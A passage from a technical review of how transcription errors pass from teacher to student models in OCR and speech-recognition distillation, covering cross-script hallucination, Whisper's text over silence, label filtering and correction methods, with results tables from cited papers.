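olmOCR-2 and LightOnOCR-2 produce more cross-script hallucinations than their relatives, by 9.6 and 9.1 percentage points respectively. About a third of each increase is matched by a drop in outputs in the right script, and the rest by drops in debris and empty outputs. On balance, the students write fluent text in the wrong script where their relatives write debris or nothing, which makes the students' failures harder to notice.

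The teachers' labels are one possible cause. GPT-4.1's labels could have taught olmOCR-2 a general tendency to always output text, since GPT-4.1 returned an empty answer less than 1% of the time and olmOCR-2 practically never did. olmOCR-2 had little chance to learn how GPT-4.1 misreads Syriac or Coptic, because its training pages were mostly English. Copying alone also would not make a student hallucinate more often than its teacher.

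The errors may also come from the starting weights. olmOCR-2 started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is not in the benchmark, so Qwen3-VL-8B is the nearest substitute. Each cell below shows the percentage of near-perfect transcriptions before the slash and the percentage in the right script after it.

| Script | GPT-4.1 | olmOCR-2 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 55 / 100 | 78 / 100 | 78 / 100 |
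| Tamil | 73 / 100 | 4 / 100 | 7 / 100 |
| Hebrew | 42 / 99 | 9 / 97 | 33 / 99 |
| Georgian | 8 / 96 | 0 / 100 | 17 / 97 |
| Khmer | 0 / 100 | 0 / 96 | 0 / 21 |
| Ethiopic | 0 / 100 | 0 / 97 | 0 / 16 |
| Canadian syllabics | 0 / 97 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

In Chinese and Tamil, olmOCR-2 scores close to Qwen3-VL-8B and far from its teacher, above the teacher in one language and below it in the other. This suggests that the starting weights explain its results in these languages. In Khmer and Ethiopic, olmOCR-2 nearly always chose the right script, as GPT-4.1 did, while Qwen3-VL-8B seldom did. This may reflect the teacher's influence, but the training pages contained hardly any Khmer, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B may already have been able to choose the right script.

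Fine-tuning on mostly Latin-script pages could also have weakened performance in other scripts. olmOCR-2 scores well below Qwen3-VL-8B in Hebrew and Georgian, which is consistent with that explanation but equally consistent with Qwen2.5-VL-7B never having read those scripts properly.

LightOnOCR-2's weakness in some scripts is better described as too little training than as lost skill, since the combined model learned to read from these pages. It matches Qwen3-VL-8B in Latin script, where both transcribe about 90% of sentences near-perfectly, but falls behind in Chinese characters (26% against 78%) and Korean (53% against 97%). Its developers warn that it is less reliable outside Latin script. Its size and image encoder may also contribute to the gap, as it has about an eighth as many parameters as Qwen3-VL-8B and its encoder comes from another company. Training on Latin script cannot explain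 why it does better than Qwen3-VL-8B in Tamil (29% against 7%) and Georgian (36% against 17%). Good labels from the much larger teacher, or the Mistral encoder, might explain those results.

The table of hallucination rates doesn't show whether the hallucinations come from the teacher's labels, the starting weights or the fine-tuning on Latin script. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model olmOCR-2 started from, has open weights, so it would be easy to run it on the GlotOCR images and see how much of olmOCR-2's behaviour was present before training on GPT-4.1's labels. Separating the effect of the labels from that of the fine-tuning would require a control student trained on correct text for the same English pages.

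dots.ocr shows that a distilled model need not fail in the same way as its relatives. Its text decoder, its labeller and the teacher behind the labeller all come from the Qwen2.5 generation, as does olmOCR-2's starting model. Yet it wrote in the wrong script less than half as often as olmOCR-2 and often wrote nothing instead. Nobody has established why. It trained on far more languages, its image encoder started from scratch, and people corrected some of its hallucinations. Any of these could have contributed.

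In the same benchmark, the successor model dots.mocr returned empty output less often than dots.ocr, only 16.3% of the time, and wrote in the wrong script 50.2% of the time. Its share of outputs in the right script was almost unchanged. A team that values dots.ocr as a teacher because it returns empty output when it cannot read a text would have to test each new version again.

### Reuse of the output as training data

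Many of these transcriptions are used to train other models. The stated purpose of olmOCR is to turn PDFs into training text for language models. To test this, Poznanski and colleagues continued training OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 50 billion tokens from academic papers, extracted either by older software or by olmOCR. The average score on six tests was 53.9% with the older text and 55.2% with olmOCR's. Better extraction helped, at least for academic papers, but an occasional invented sentence would hardly affect an average like this.

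Li and colleagues propose using dots.ocr's output to train vision-language models, for example by having them fill in masked words or predict the text of the next page. If dots.ocr misread a word, the new model would be trained to treat that misreading as correct.

*Mobilizing the Archive* (Meng, Bateman and Anastasopoulos, 2026) has already used dots.ocr's output to collect training data for 20 extremely low-resource languages from scanned grammars and dictionaries. After dots.ocr transcribed the pages, a second model, Qwen3.5-27B, used each page image and its transcription to extract sentences printed with their translations. Filtering left an average of 2,578 sentence pairs per language.

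To choose the OCR model, the researchers tested three models on clean pages they had rendered in over 200 languages. dots.ocr had the lowest character error rate, at 7.9%. Rerunning it at a higher temperature whenever it got stuck in a loop reduced the rate to 5.7%. Old scans are probably harder to read than these pages.

Accents and other marks caused many of the errors. In Tsez, a language of the Caucasus, the transcriptions contained letters such as ā, ç and ġ, while existing Tsez data uses letters such as ä, č and š. Meng and colleagues inspected sample pages and wrote rules to correct common errors. Such rules work when a model makes the same substitution every time and the wrong letter has no other use in the language, but they cannot restore a distinction that the model has erased. In Gitxsan, spoken in western Canada, a line under a letter such as K marks a different consonant. dots.ocr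 did not recognise the line, so both consonants came out as K, and the researchers did not try to restore the line.

The sentence pairs still helped another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, translate. When Meng and colleagues put up to 512 of them in its prompt, its average score rose from 14.5 to 30.3 for translating into the 20 languages and from 31.4 to 38.3 for translating out of them. The scores measure overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100.

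They also fine-tuned NLLB, Meta's translation model, on the pairs, so any remaining OCR errors became part of its training data. Its average score for translating into the nine languages it already supported fell from 36.7 to 21.2. The researchers blame the small amount of data. Outdated spellings in the books and the OCR errors may also have contributed, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

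To test how much the errors with marks mattered, Meng and colleagues removed all such marks from the example and test sentences in six languages and repeated the translations made by prompting. Translation into the languages improved by 0.9 points on average, and translation out of them got worse by 1.0. They conclude that the errors had a limited effect. But removing the marks from the test sentences also removes any penalty for leaving them out. Scores for translating into Tsez, Gitxsan and Dinka rose by 1.6 to 3.0 points, which suggests that wrong or missing marks had lowered the earlier scores in those languages. The test shows that a model can translate reasonably well without the marks, but not that a model trained on this text would write Gitxsan correctly.

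## Tests of filtering: which teacher errors it removes and which it leaves

Meng and colleagues wrote rules to repair some of dots.ocr's mistakes. Many teams instead discard the teacher outputs that look wrong and train the student on the rest, which takes less work. This filtering works well against badly wrong labels but less well against small mistakes that the teacher makes all the time. It can also leave the student with no examples of the situations in which the teacher fails.

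### How the usual filters work

The most direct filter compares each pseudo-label with a human transcript. For Distil-Whisper, Gandhi and colleagues put both texts into the same format and discarded the clip if the word error rate between them was above a threshold. They had human transcripts for all of their audio but trained on Whisper's, partly because Whisper formats its text consistently.

To choose the threshold, a series of students was trained for 10,000 steps each. Without a filter, the average word error rate on 14 validation sets was 13.4%. Discarding labels with an error rate above 80% removed 6.2% of the data and lowered the average to 12.1%. A threshold of 10% removed 45.4% of the data and lowered the average to 11.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing the small share of labels that were almost entirely wrong.

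Even the 10% threshold lets small errors through. One wrong word in a 20-word clip is an error rate of 5%, so if the teacher always misspells the same common word, thousands of transcripts with that error can pass the filter. But if the teacher miswrites a letter that occurs in most words, the filter discards nearly every clip containing that letter, leaving the student few examples to learn it from.

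Without human transcripts, a team can filter labels by the teacher's confidence. A common score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the teacher gave to the tokens it wrote, and the team discards labels that score below a chosen threshold. For example, four tokens with probabilities of 90%, 90%, 90% and 10% score about 52%. Entropy, a related measure, is higher when the teacher spreads its probability more widely over alternatives. Both measures reflect the teacher's uncertainty, not whether the label is correct, so a label in which the teacher writes "e" for ə with 95% confidence easily passes the filter.

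Another option is to run a second model on the same input, use its output as the reference transcript, and discard the label if the two outputs differ too much. This catches mistakes that only one model makes but, like the drafting method in MDPBench, misses mistakes that both make.

The simplest filters are rules about a transcript's form. Thorbecke, Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Streaming Transducer ASR Prototyping via Knowledge Distillation with Whisper*, removed labels that consisted of one word repeated three or more times, contained an implausibly long word, or had fewer than one word or more than four words per second of audio. Such rules catch loops and some invented text, but they miss incorrect transcripts that are fluent and about the right length.

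The first of these filters is unavailable for a language with no transcripts. Confidence scores require the teacher's probabilities, which a commercial service may not return, and agreement requires a second model that supports the language. If all three are unavailable, only the rules are left, and their limits on word length and speaking rate must be reset for each language.

Thorbecke and colleagues trained a small student speech recogniser from scratch on Whisper large-v3 transcripts that had been filtered by rules, and a control of the same design on human transcripts of the same collections. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much error can remain after filtering. The student had the higher word error rate in all six languages. The gap was 0.8 percentage points in Spanish (8.9% against 8.1%) and 2.0 in German, but 7.9 in Catalan (12.8% against 4.9%). They didn't train a student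 on unfiltered transcripts, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors the rules removed.

### Filtering Arabic and Swahili without transcripts

In *uDistil-Whisper*, Waheed and colleagues tested several filters that need no human transcripts. Their teacher, the second large version of Whisper, labelled about 100 hours of Arabic from seven collections, in both standard Arabic and dialects. The students started from a selection of the teacher's layers. Besides the teacher's confidence and entropy, the researchers tried four filters that use other models:

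- SeamlessM4T, Meta's speech model, transcribed the same audio, and they measured how far its transcript differed from Whisper's.
- SONAR, which represents speech and text as comparable lists of numbers, scored how well each label matched its audio.
- AceGPT, an Arabic language model, scored how probable the label was as a piece of text.
- A speech synthesiser read the label aloud, and a program compared the result with the original recording.

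Each filter removed about 27% of the segments, in order to leave as much data as a human-transcript filter with a threshold of 80%. One passage of the paper instead gives 27% as the share kept. The table shows word error rates for the larger of two student designs. The benchmark column averages five test sets of standard, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and four of its figures are calculated from the published results for each set.

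| Filter used for the student's labels | Five benchmarks | Saudi recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 70.7 |
| Human transcripts | 35.3 | 66.9 |
| SONAR similarity | 35.5 | 58.7 |
| Agreement with SeamlessM4T | 36.3 | 64.6 |
| Teacher's confidence | 37.5 | 66.2 |
| Teacher's entropy | 37.6 | 68.3 |
| Probability under AceGPT | 39.4 | 73.4 |
| Synthesised speech | 39.6 | 73.3 |
| *Whisper, the teacher* | *41.9* | *69.8* |

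Waheed and colleagues report that their best students beat the teacher by 5 to 7 points. On the benchmarks, the student trained on data filtered with SONAR beat the teacher by 6.4 points, and a student trained on unfiltered data beat it by 1.8, so filtering accounts for most of the gain. The best label-free filters also did about as well as filters that use human transcripts, which is encouraging for languages that have no transcripts.

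The gain was uneven. On a test set of mainly standard Arabic, the SONAR student had a slightly higher error rate than its teacher (13.1% against 11.4%). On Moroccan speech, its error rate was much lower than the teacher's (80.4% against 99.2%). Much of the average improvement comes from speech that the teacher could hardly transcribe, and the student was still nearly useless on it. This fits the English results, in which removing the worst labels helped most.

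Increasing the audio from 100 to 500 hours lowered the best benchmark average only from 35.5% to 35.1%. Theory predicts a plateau like this when the remaining errors are consistent, though the student's size could also explain it.

The ranking of the filters depended on the student. For the smaller student, filtering by agreement with SeamlessM4T worked better than filtering with SONAR, and a confidence filter based on entropy raised the error rate on the Saudi recordings from 78.4% to 92.0%.

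The researchers also tested how well three of the scores identified badly transcribed segments. They measured how often each score ranked a random bad label below a random good one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Agreement with SeamlessM4T reached 0.82, SONAR 0.77, and the confidence of the teacher, Whisper, 0.68. Scores based on other models were apparently better at detecting Whisper's mistakes than Whisper's own probabilities.

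However, SeamlessM4T recognised Arabic better than the teacher did. Its average error rate on the five benchmarks was 32.3%, lower than any student's in the table, so the team could have used it as the teacher instead. A language with a second model this good is not among the hardest cases. Waheed and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for languages the helper models support.

A repeat of the experiment in Swahili used agreement with SeamlessM4T as the filter. On readings from the Bible, the teacher's word error rate was 101.3% and the larger student's was 58.9%. On another collection, the rates were 217.1% and 73.8%. A rate of 217% is possible only if the teacher added a lot of text, so the student must have avoided much of that error. The student did worse than the teacher on one unfamiliar test set, with a rate of 52.2% compared with 46.7%. Students trained on data filtered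 with human transcripts did about equally well, but no Swahili student was trained on unfiltered data, so it is unknown how much the filter helped.

### Self-training on printed Indian scripts

Confidence filtering is riskier when a model trains on its own output, because nothing outside the model can contradict it. Manna, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Adaptation of Indic Printed OCR*, used it to adapt an existing OCR model to old print in Hindi, Punjabi and Kannada. The Hindi and Punjabi pages were parliamentary records from the 1960s, with faded ink and broken letters, and the Kannada pages came from books printed between 1900 and 2000. Software cut the pages into between 80,000 and 131,000 word images per language. The training then went in rounds:

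1. The current model reads every unlabelled word and gives each reading a confidence score.
2. Readings that score at least 0.95 become pseudo-labels and join the training set. Their images leave the unlabelled pool.
3. The model trains on the enlarged set, and the program keeps the new version if it does better on a validation set with known answers.
4. Every ten rounds, the threshold falls by 5%, to a minimum of 0.5. The process ends when the model stops improving or no confident readings are left.

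The falling threshold is meant to let the model learn from easy words before it labels harder ones. Manna and colleagues report that the share of words read correctly rose by 4% in Hindi and by 5% in Punjabi and Kannada. Despite the paper's title, the method uses human labels for 3,000 to 5,000 words per language in the initial training set, plus more for validation. This is still much less work than labelling 100,000 words.

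In this scheme, a word that the model misreads with high confidence joins the training set and is never relabelled, so every later round trains on the mistake. The confidence score also sums log-probabilities over the characters in a word, so long words tend to score lower than short ones. If the model gives each character a probability of 99%, a three-letter word scores 97% and a ten-letter word 90%. The early rounds may therefore favour short words, which would matter most in Kannada, where long words are more common. The overall gains do not show whether errors on particular letters became rarer or more entrenched.

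### What Whisper writes when nobody is speaking

Whisper also produces text from silence, an error that hardly shows up in the tests described so far because their input always contained something to transcribe. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) quotes users who found that, in Arabic, Whisper always transcribed complete silence as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". German users got a subtitling credit for the broadcaster ZDF. Whisper presumably learned these lines from subtitles in its training data, and it produces them so regularly that they count as systematic errors.

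The correct transcript of audio without speech is empty, so *Calm-Whisper* (2025) counts any output as a hallucination. The reported rates for Whisper large-v3 vary widely with the recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% from earlier research. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports 95.2% on a collection of city noises, higher than the 67.0% for a much smaller version of Whisper.

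The measured hallucination rate also depends on what counts as a hallucination. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested the same large model on 42 clips of room tone, the faint sound of an empty room. The model produced words on 61.9% of the clips and some output, if only a full stop, on all of them. It produced words on 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. The tests left out the safeguards in Whisper's own software, such as retrying at a higher temperature, as do some production systems.

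Zolkepli cites research by Koenecke and colleagues on recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence.

### Whether filtering leaves the behaviour in place

Zolkepli, who works at the Malaysian company Scicom, argues that filtering out text the teacher invents for audio without speech doesn't stop the student from inventing text too. When Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over music, a good filter discards the clip. The student then trains only on clips that Whisper transcribed correctly, nearly all of which contain speech. It never sees an example in which the right answer is to write nothing, so when the audio is silent it generates text from its language prior, as its teacher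 does.

Many models could be affected. Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, a Japanese model, were both trained on Whisper's transcripts. NVIDIA used Whisper to label Granary, a collection in 25 European languages, and removed hallucinations partly with lists of known phrases. It then trained two models, Canary and Parakeet, on Granary.

Zolkepli ran Whisper on 8,000 clips from each of seven collections to show how rarely speech collections reveal the failure. A clip counted as a failure if Whisper repeated a token at least six times in a row, or wrote words where a voice detector found no speech. Whisper failed on 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, whose podcasts and YouTube videos are cut to the parts with speech. It failed on 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which also comes from YouTube but is not cut this way. AudioSet also has more background noise, so cutting may not explain the whole difference.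 A collection with few speechless clips gives Whisper little chance to fail on speechless audio, and for the same reason it would give a student trained on it almost no practice at staying silent.

The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli tested only Whisper and models fine-tuned from it, not a distilled student. The argument also combines two possible causes. If the filter has removed every invented sentence, the student cannot learn to invent them from the labels. A control student trained on human transcripts of the same speech would also lack silent examples, so to that extent the failure is not inherited as defined here, and resembles olmOCR's trouble with blank pages. A student such as Distil-Whisper could still inherit the teacher's particular phrases through the layers copied from Whisper.

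Gandhi and colleagues' measurements suggest that the student hallucinated less than its teacher, Whisper. On long recordings, the student inserted 2.1 extra words for every 100 words in the correct transcript, compared with 3.3 for Whisper. It also produced fewer repeated five-word sequences (18,503 against 23,792), though speakers did say some of these. But it substituted one word for another more often (5.3% against 3.9%). The recordings contain speech with pauses in between, so they test the claim only in part, but the results count against a simple version of it, in which the student keeps the teacher's behaviour unchanged.

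Some of Zolkepli's results bear on this question indirectly. Whisper's "turbo" version has only four decoder layers instead of 32, yet it wrote words on 59.5% of the room-tone clips and 96.7% of the music clips, almost as often as the full model. Having few layers evidently doesn't prevent a model from writing words on such clips. Loops seem to depend more on the individual model. Turbo looped on only 17.2% of the clips that had made the full model loop.

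A direct test would run Whisper, Distil-Whisper and a control student on the same clips without speech. The control would have the same copied layers as Distil-Whisper but be trained on human transcripts. Another student, trained from scratch on Whisper's filtered transcripts, would show how much of the behaviour depends on the copied weights. If that student also produced text for silent clips, but with different phrases, a lack of silent training examples would be the more likely cause.

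### Using distillation against hallucination

Distillation can also transmit good behaviour if the teacher works under easier conditions than the student. In *Listen Like a Teacher*, Tripathi, Menon and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher clean recordings and a student, a small version of Whisper, the same recordings with added noise. The student trained on correct transcripts rather than the teacher's, but the training also rewarded it for matching the teacher's internal representations and attending to the same parts of the audio. About 1% of the training clips contained only noise and had empty transcripts.

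The researchers also changed the student's design to draw on several layers of sound processing instead of only the last layer. The table gives word error rates averaged over clean audio and five levels of noise. The middle column shows results for the same small Whisper model fine-tuned on the noisy recordings without a teacher, and the last column shows results for a student made from that model with the Distil-Whisper recipe.

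| Language | New method | Fine-tuning alone | Distil-Whisper recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 57.4 | 63.4 | 69.7 |
| French | 28.2 | 33.1 | 40.6 |
| Hindi | 18.6 | 21.4 | 51.4 |
| English | 8.6 | 12.5 | 50.4 |

The new method was best in every language, though most of the improvement seems to come from the design change. On Hindi with the loudest noise, fine-tuning alone gave an error rate of 42.8%. Adding only the teacher lowered it to 42.5%, adding only the new design lowered it to 40.7%, and adding both lowered it to 38.1%. When the student instead matched the teacher's output probabilities, as in ordinary distillation, the rate rose to 46.5%.

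The student trained with the Distil-Whisper recipe had only two decoder layers and much less training data than the original Distil-Whisper, so its poor results do not show that the recipe causes hallucination. Tripathi and colleagues judged hallucination by how close the output was in meaning to the correct transcript, so they too did not test audio without speech.

### Training on silence and on spoken phrases

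The obvious remedy is to add recordings without speech to the training data, each paired with an empty transcript. NVIDIA did this for Canary, so Zolkepli's argument applies less directly to that model. Mesolitica, a Malaysian developer, did it when fine-tuning Whisper's turbo version for Malay. The fine-tuned model output words for 9.3% of Zolkepli's clips of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the original turbo.

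But the fine-tuned model also missed real speech. It recovered 41.1% of short phrases that were actually spoken, while turbo recovered 68.0%. It wrote nothing for 58.0% of clips that contained a word or phrase repeated several times. Its accuracy in other languages fell sharply, although its specialisation in Malay could explain that.

Silent examples can have this effect because a model can fit them without learning to tell silence from speech. It can become less likely to output any text, or it can avoid the phrases it used to hallucinate. If nobody says "thank you for watching" in the other training clips, training doesn't penalise the model for dropping the phrase when somebody does say it.

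Zolkepli therefore added recordings of the invented phrases. These came from a list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages, partly taken from the lists NVIDIA had used to filter Granary. Zolkepli removed phrases seen only once and had speech synthesisers read the rest aloud, which gave 22,845 training clips. The target for each of these clips was the spoken phrase, while the target for silent clips was still empty, so the model could get both right only by using the sound.

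Zolkepli then fine-tuned 33 pairs of models from Whisper large-v3. The two models in each pair differed only in whether their training data included the spoken phrases. The table shows the pair that includes the model Zolkepli rates best overall.

| Training | Wrote words on speechless recordings | Recovered spoken phrases |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.9% | 69.8% |
| Silent examples without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% |
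| Silent examples and spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% |

In this pair, the model trained without the phrases wrote words on fewer speechless recordings, but the pair is an exception. In 31 of the 33 pairs, the model trained with the phrases wrote words on fewer of them, and in 32 it recovered more phrases. Most of the models trained without the phrases still wrote words on over 90% of the speechless recordings. On room tone, the best model wrote words on one of 42 clips, down from 26.

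Zolkepli collected the speechless recordings because a model failed on them, which partly explains the original model's 99.9%. The test phrases came from the same kind of synthetic speech as the training phrases, which probably helped the second group of models to recover them. Adding the phrases also reduced the share of silent clips from 77% to 47%. Zolkepli regards this reduction as part of how the method works, but it leaves open whether the invented phrases themselves matter or the same amount of other speech would have done as well. Training a third set of models with ordinary speech in place of the phrases would settle that.

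The method also increased errors in other languages. Across 58 languages, the original model's average character error rate was 30.5%, and every fine-tuned model's was higher. The best overall fine-tuned model averaged 39.8%, although its performance in English hardly changed.

Filtering requires a tool that is accurate in the language being filtered. Zolkepli used Whisper to check that each synthetic clip was intelligible, and had to exclude nine languages, including Burmese, in which Whisper was too inaccurate for this check. Whisper's character error rate on real Khmer speech was 158%, so it could hardly distinguish a good Khmer recording from a bad one.

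## Correction experiments: what removes an inherited error

Filtering discards bad labels without replacing them. Other researchers have tried to correct errors by changing the student's weights, the teacher's influence or the source of the training targets. These experiments also provide evidence about cause, because if changing only the targets removes an error, the old targets were sustaining it. Adaptive-SeqKD provides such evidence because it changed only the teacher's translations and made loops rarer. Zolkepli's spoken-phrase remedy also changed which recordings were used for training, so its effect can't be attributed to the targets alone.

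### Subtracting the effect of pseudo-labels

*Pseudo2Real* (Lin, Li Liang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how training on pseudo-labels changes a speech recogniser's weights, then reverses part of that change. The method needs source recordings with human transcripts and target recordings without them.

1. Train two copies of the same model on the source recordings, one with the human transcripts and one with a teacher's transcripts.
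2. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's.
3. Train a third copy on the teacher's transcripts of the target recordings.
4. Add a fraction of the difference to the third copy's weights.

With θ for a model's weights, this is

τ = θ(source, human) − θ(source, pseudo)

θ(corrected) = θ(target, pseudo) + λτ

Both source copies were trained on the same recordings, so apart from chance differences in training, τ reflects only the change of labels. In one of the paper's examples, the teacher transcribes "said" as "side". If it does so for many speakers, τ should contain a shift from "side" back to "said", and the last step applies that shift to speakers who have no human transcripts. The method therefore assumes that the teacher makes similar mistakes on both sets of recordings. In most of the tests, the error rate was lowest when the strength λ was 0.2 to 0.3 and rose sharply at higher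 values.

The recordings came from *AfriSpeech-200* (Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues, 2023), a collection of English read aloud by African speakers. Lin and colleagues split ten accents into two groups, one with Igbo, Swahili, Hausa, Zulu and Twi and the other with Yoruba, Ijaw, Afrikaans, Idoma and Setswana. Each group served once as the source and once as the target. In the main test, the same Whisper model was both teacher and student, which makes it self-training rather than distillation from a stronger model. The table shows word error rates averaged over the ten accents.

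| Training | Whisper Tiny | Whisper Small |
|---|---|---|
| None | 106.5 | 54.9 |
| Human transcripts of the other five accents | 88.2 | 48.6 |
| Pseudo-labels | 89.3 | 47.2 |
| Pseudo-labels with a confidence filter | 88.7 | 48.8 |
| Pseudo-labels rewritten by a text-correction model | 83.8 | 55.6 |
| Pseudo-labels, then the Pseudo2Real correction | 57.7 | 45.0 |
| Human transcripts of the target accents | 62.6 | 41.0 |

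The last row is the control student. For Whisper Small, pseudo-labels raised the error rate by 6.2 percentage points compared with the control. The correction removed 2.2 of those points, while the confidence filter raised the error rate further. The correction lowered the error rate on eight accents but raised it on Hausa from 58.2% to 78.0%.

For Whisper Tiny, the corrected model beat the control, so the correction must have done more than remove errors that came from the labels. About 81% of the improvement comes from four accents on which the uncorrected student had an error rate above 100% and so must have invented many words. On Twi, the control inserted 670 words and the corrected model inserted 262, while both made similar numbers of substitutions and omissions. Lin and colleagues suggest that the source models passed on a general resistance to hallucination. But the Twi test has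 only 58 clips, so a few runaway transcripts could produce a gap that large.

Individual sentences give clearer evidence of inheritance. In the training data, the teacher turned "survived" into "as a vif". In one test sentence, Whisper Tiny transcribed "survives" correctly before any further training, as "is a vice" after training on pseudo-labels, and correctly again after the correction. The pseudo-labels evidently introduced that mistake. In the same sentence, the corrected model still wrote "politics" for "polyps".

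In another example, the teacher ended a sentence about figure skating with the words "full stop", which are not in the human transcript. The student then added "full stop" to a test sentence about May Day in Nigeria, and the corrected model did not. Lin and colleagues call this an inherited hallucination, but the teacher may have transcribed what it heard, because Olatunji and colleagues had told their speakers to read punctuation marks aloud. In that case, the correction taught the student to write the mark instead of the words. Learning this convention cannot explain most of Whisper Tiny's improvement, because the model trained on human transcripts of the other accents could have learned it too, and its error rate was still 88.2%.

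Results varied when the teacher was a separate, larger model. On five accents, the error rate of a Tiny student of Whisper Large fell from 65.2% to 48.5%, but that of a Small student of the same teacher rose from 45.0% to 45.4%. Lin and colleagues sorted the source speakers into eight groups by voice, computed a difference for each group and averaged the differences. This lowered the Small student's error rate to 41.9% but required 16 source models instead of two.

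These experiments all concern accents of one well-resourced language. A team working on Azerbaijani would need human transcripts from a source where the teacher makes the same mistakes. Turkish pages would not help with ə, because Turkish does not use that letter.

### Deciding when to trust the teacher

*When Does Knowledge Distillation Hurt?* (Sumit, Srizon and colleagues, 2026) kept the teacher fixed and varied how much the student learned from it. The task was to summarise Bangla news, using 141,200 articles with human summaries. The student, with 60 million parameters, learned from the human summaries and from the probabilities that a teacher four times its size gave to each token. A control student learned from the human summaries alone. The study scored the results with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with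 the human one. The teacher scored 0.2998, the control 0.2365 and the distilled student 0.2368, so distillation gained 0.0003.

To find out why, they took 5,000 training examples and calculated the direction in which the teacher's signal on each one would push the student's weights. They compared this with the direction that would reduce the student's loss on 300 validation articles. If the two directions agree, the teacher helps on that example. By this estimate, 51.3% of the examples were harmful or neutral, so the helpful and harmful pushes could roughly cancel out. The estimate covers only one small step of training, and it depends on the data. On a filtered subset of 20,000 articles, only 19.7% of the examples were harmful or neutral.

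The teacher's confidence explained less than 1% of the variation in whether an example helped. Weighting examples by confidence gave a student score of 0.2364, no better than the control. These results are further reason to doubt confidence filters, at least for whole examples.

The researchers then tried two corrections:

- CHAD trains a small program to predict from 13 simple features how well each example's push agrees with the useful direction, and gives the teacher more weight where the prediction is high. The student scored 0.2541.
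- EWAD+CPDP sets the teacher's weight token by token, according to its confidence in that token, and adds a loose constraint from a second teacher. The student scored 0.2587.

These gains are hard to interpret. CHAD converts an agreement score *s*, from −1 to 1, into a weight of (s + 1)/2. Typical scores were about 0.16 above or below zero, so most weights would lie between roughly 0.42 and 0.58. This is close to halving the teacher's influence on every example. Training a student with the weight fixed at 0.5 would show whether weighting examples differently matters. EWAD+CPDP used a learning rate six times the control's, which could account for part of its gain. Each score on the full dataset also comes from a single training run. In three runs on the smaller subset, CHAD's average gain was 0.0046.

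Sumit and colleagues also tested EWAD+CPDP in 15 other languages, using 1,500 articles per language. It beat the control in ten, and the average score rose from 0.1534 to 0.1579, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sinhala rose from 0.092 to 0.136, while Nepali fell from 0.183 to 0.145. The method did best in a group of languages where the researchers expected the two teachers to have learned different things, but with one run per language and about 150 test articles, chance could also produce this pattern.

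An earlier paper from the same university, *Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization* (Sumit, Roy and colleagues, 2026), found that simply matching the teacher's probabilities gave the most reliable gains among the methods it compared on two Bangla datasets. This is hard to reconcile with the later experiment, which shows that a better model's probabilities can add almost nothing to human targets. Neither result shows which errors the student inherits, because ROUGE-L measures only overlap.

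### Correcting the teacher with checked answers

Bangla news sites supply human summaries in bulk, but most tasks in low-resource languages have nothing comparable. Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, propose a method for language models that uses no correct answers to the target questions. Like residual-as-teacher, it corrects the teacher on source examples while the student learns on target ones. It needs a way to check a finished answer to a source question and give it a reward between 0 and 1. Each round has four steps:

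1. The original teacher answers a source question. The method cuts the answer off at a random point and takes two candidates for the next token, one from the teacher and one from the current student.
2. It picks one of them, has a pretrained reference model complete the answer, and checks the result.
3. It moves an adjustable copy of the teacher towards the picked token, or skips the update. The lower the reward, the more often it skips.
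4. The student answers some target questions and shifts towards the probabilities that the corrected copy gives to those answers.

Hu and colleagues prove that the student approaches the best one possible for its design. The guaranteed rate is slow, since halving the error bound takes about 16 times as many rounds. The scheme needs few checked answers but a lot of computation. A thousand rounds would use 1,000 checked answers and about 1.5 million answers from the student.

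They also prove that copying a teacher directly can fail even if the teacher is better than every possible student. Their example has eight yes-or-no questions in two groups of four. The student is too simple to distinguish questions within a group, so it gives them all the same probability of "yes". The right answer is "yes" for three questions in the first group and two in the second. Under their scoring, which also penalises departures from a reference model that guesses at random, the best student answers "yes" 62% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. The teacher favours the right answer on seven of the eight questions, but it has little confidence in its answer to one question in each group. A student that copies the teacher answers "yes" 58% of the time in the first group and 57% in the second, so it hardly distinguishes the groups.

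The main proof assumes that a single adjustment corrects the teacher on both source and target questions. If the adjustment fits the target questions imperfectly, the guarantee loosens by 2λHδ. Here λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model, *H* is the maximum answer length in tokens, and δ is the largest remaining error in a token's log-probability. For a page of 1,000 tokens, with λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee loosens by 2. The reward only ranges from 0 to 1, so the guarantee would mean little for transcribing whole pages. Hu and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a language model.

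### Rewards from known page source

Developers of OCR models already use checkable rewards. For olmOCR 2, described in *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a web page resembling each of 2,186 real pages, at about 12 cents a page. Software turned the web pages into images and derived 30,381 pass-or-fail tests from their code. A test might require that a phrase is present, that one sentence comes before another, or that two table cells are next to each other. As with the synthetic documents behind dots.ocr, the image is made from the text the model wrote, so the tests match the image even where Claude misread the original page.

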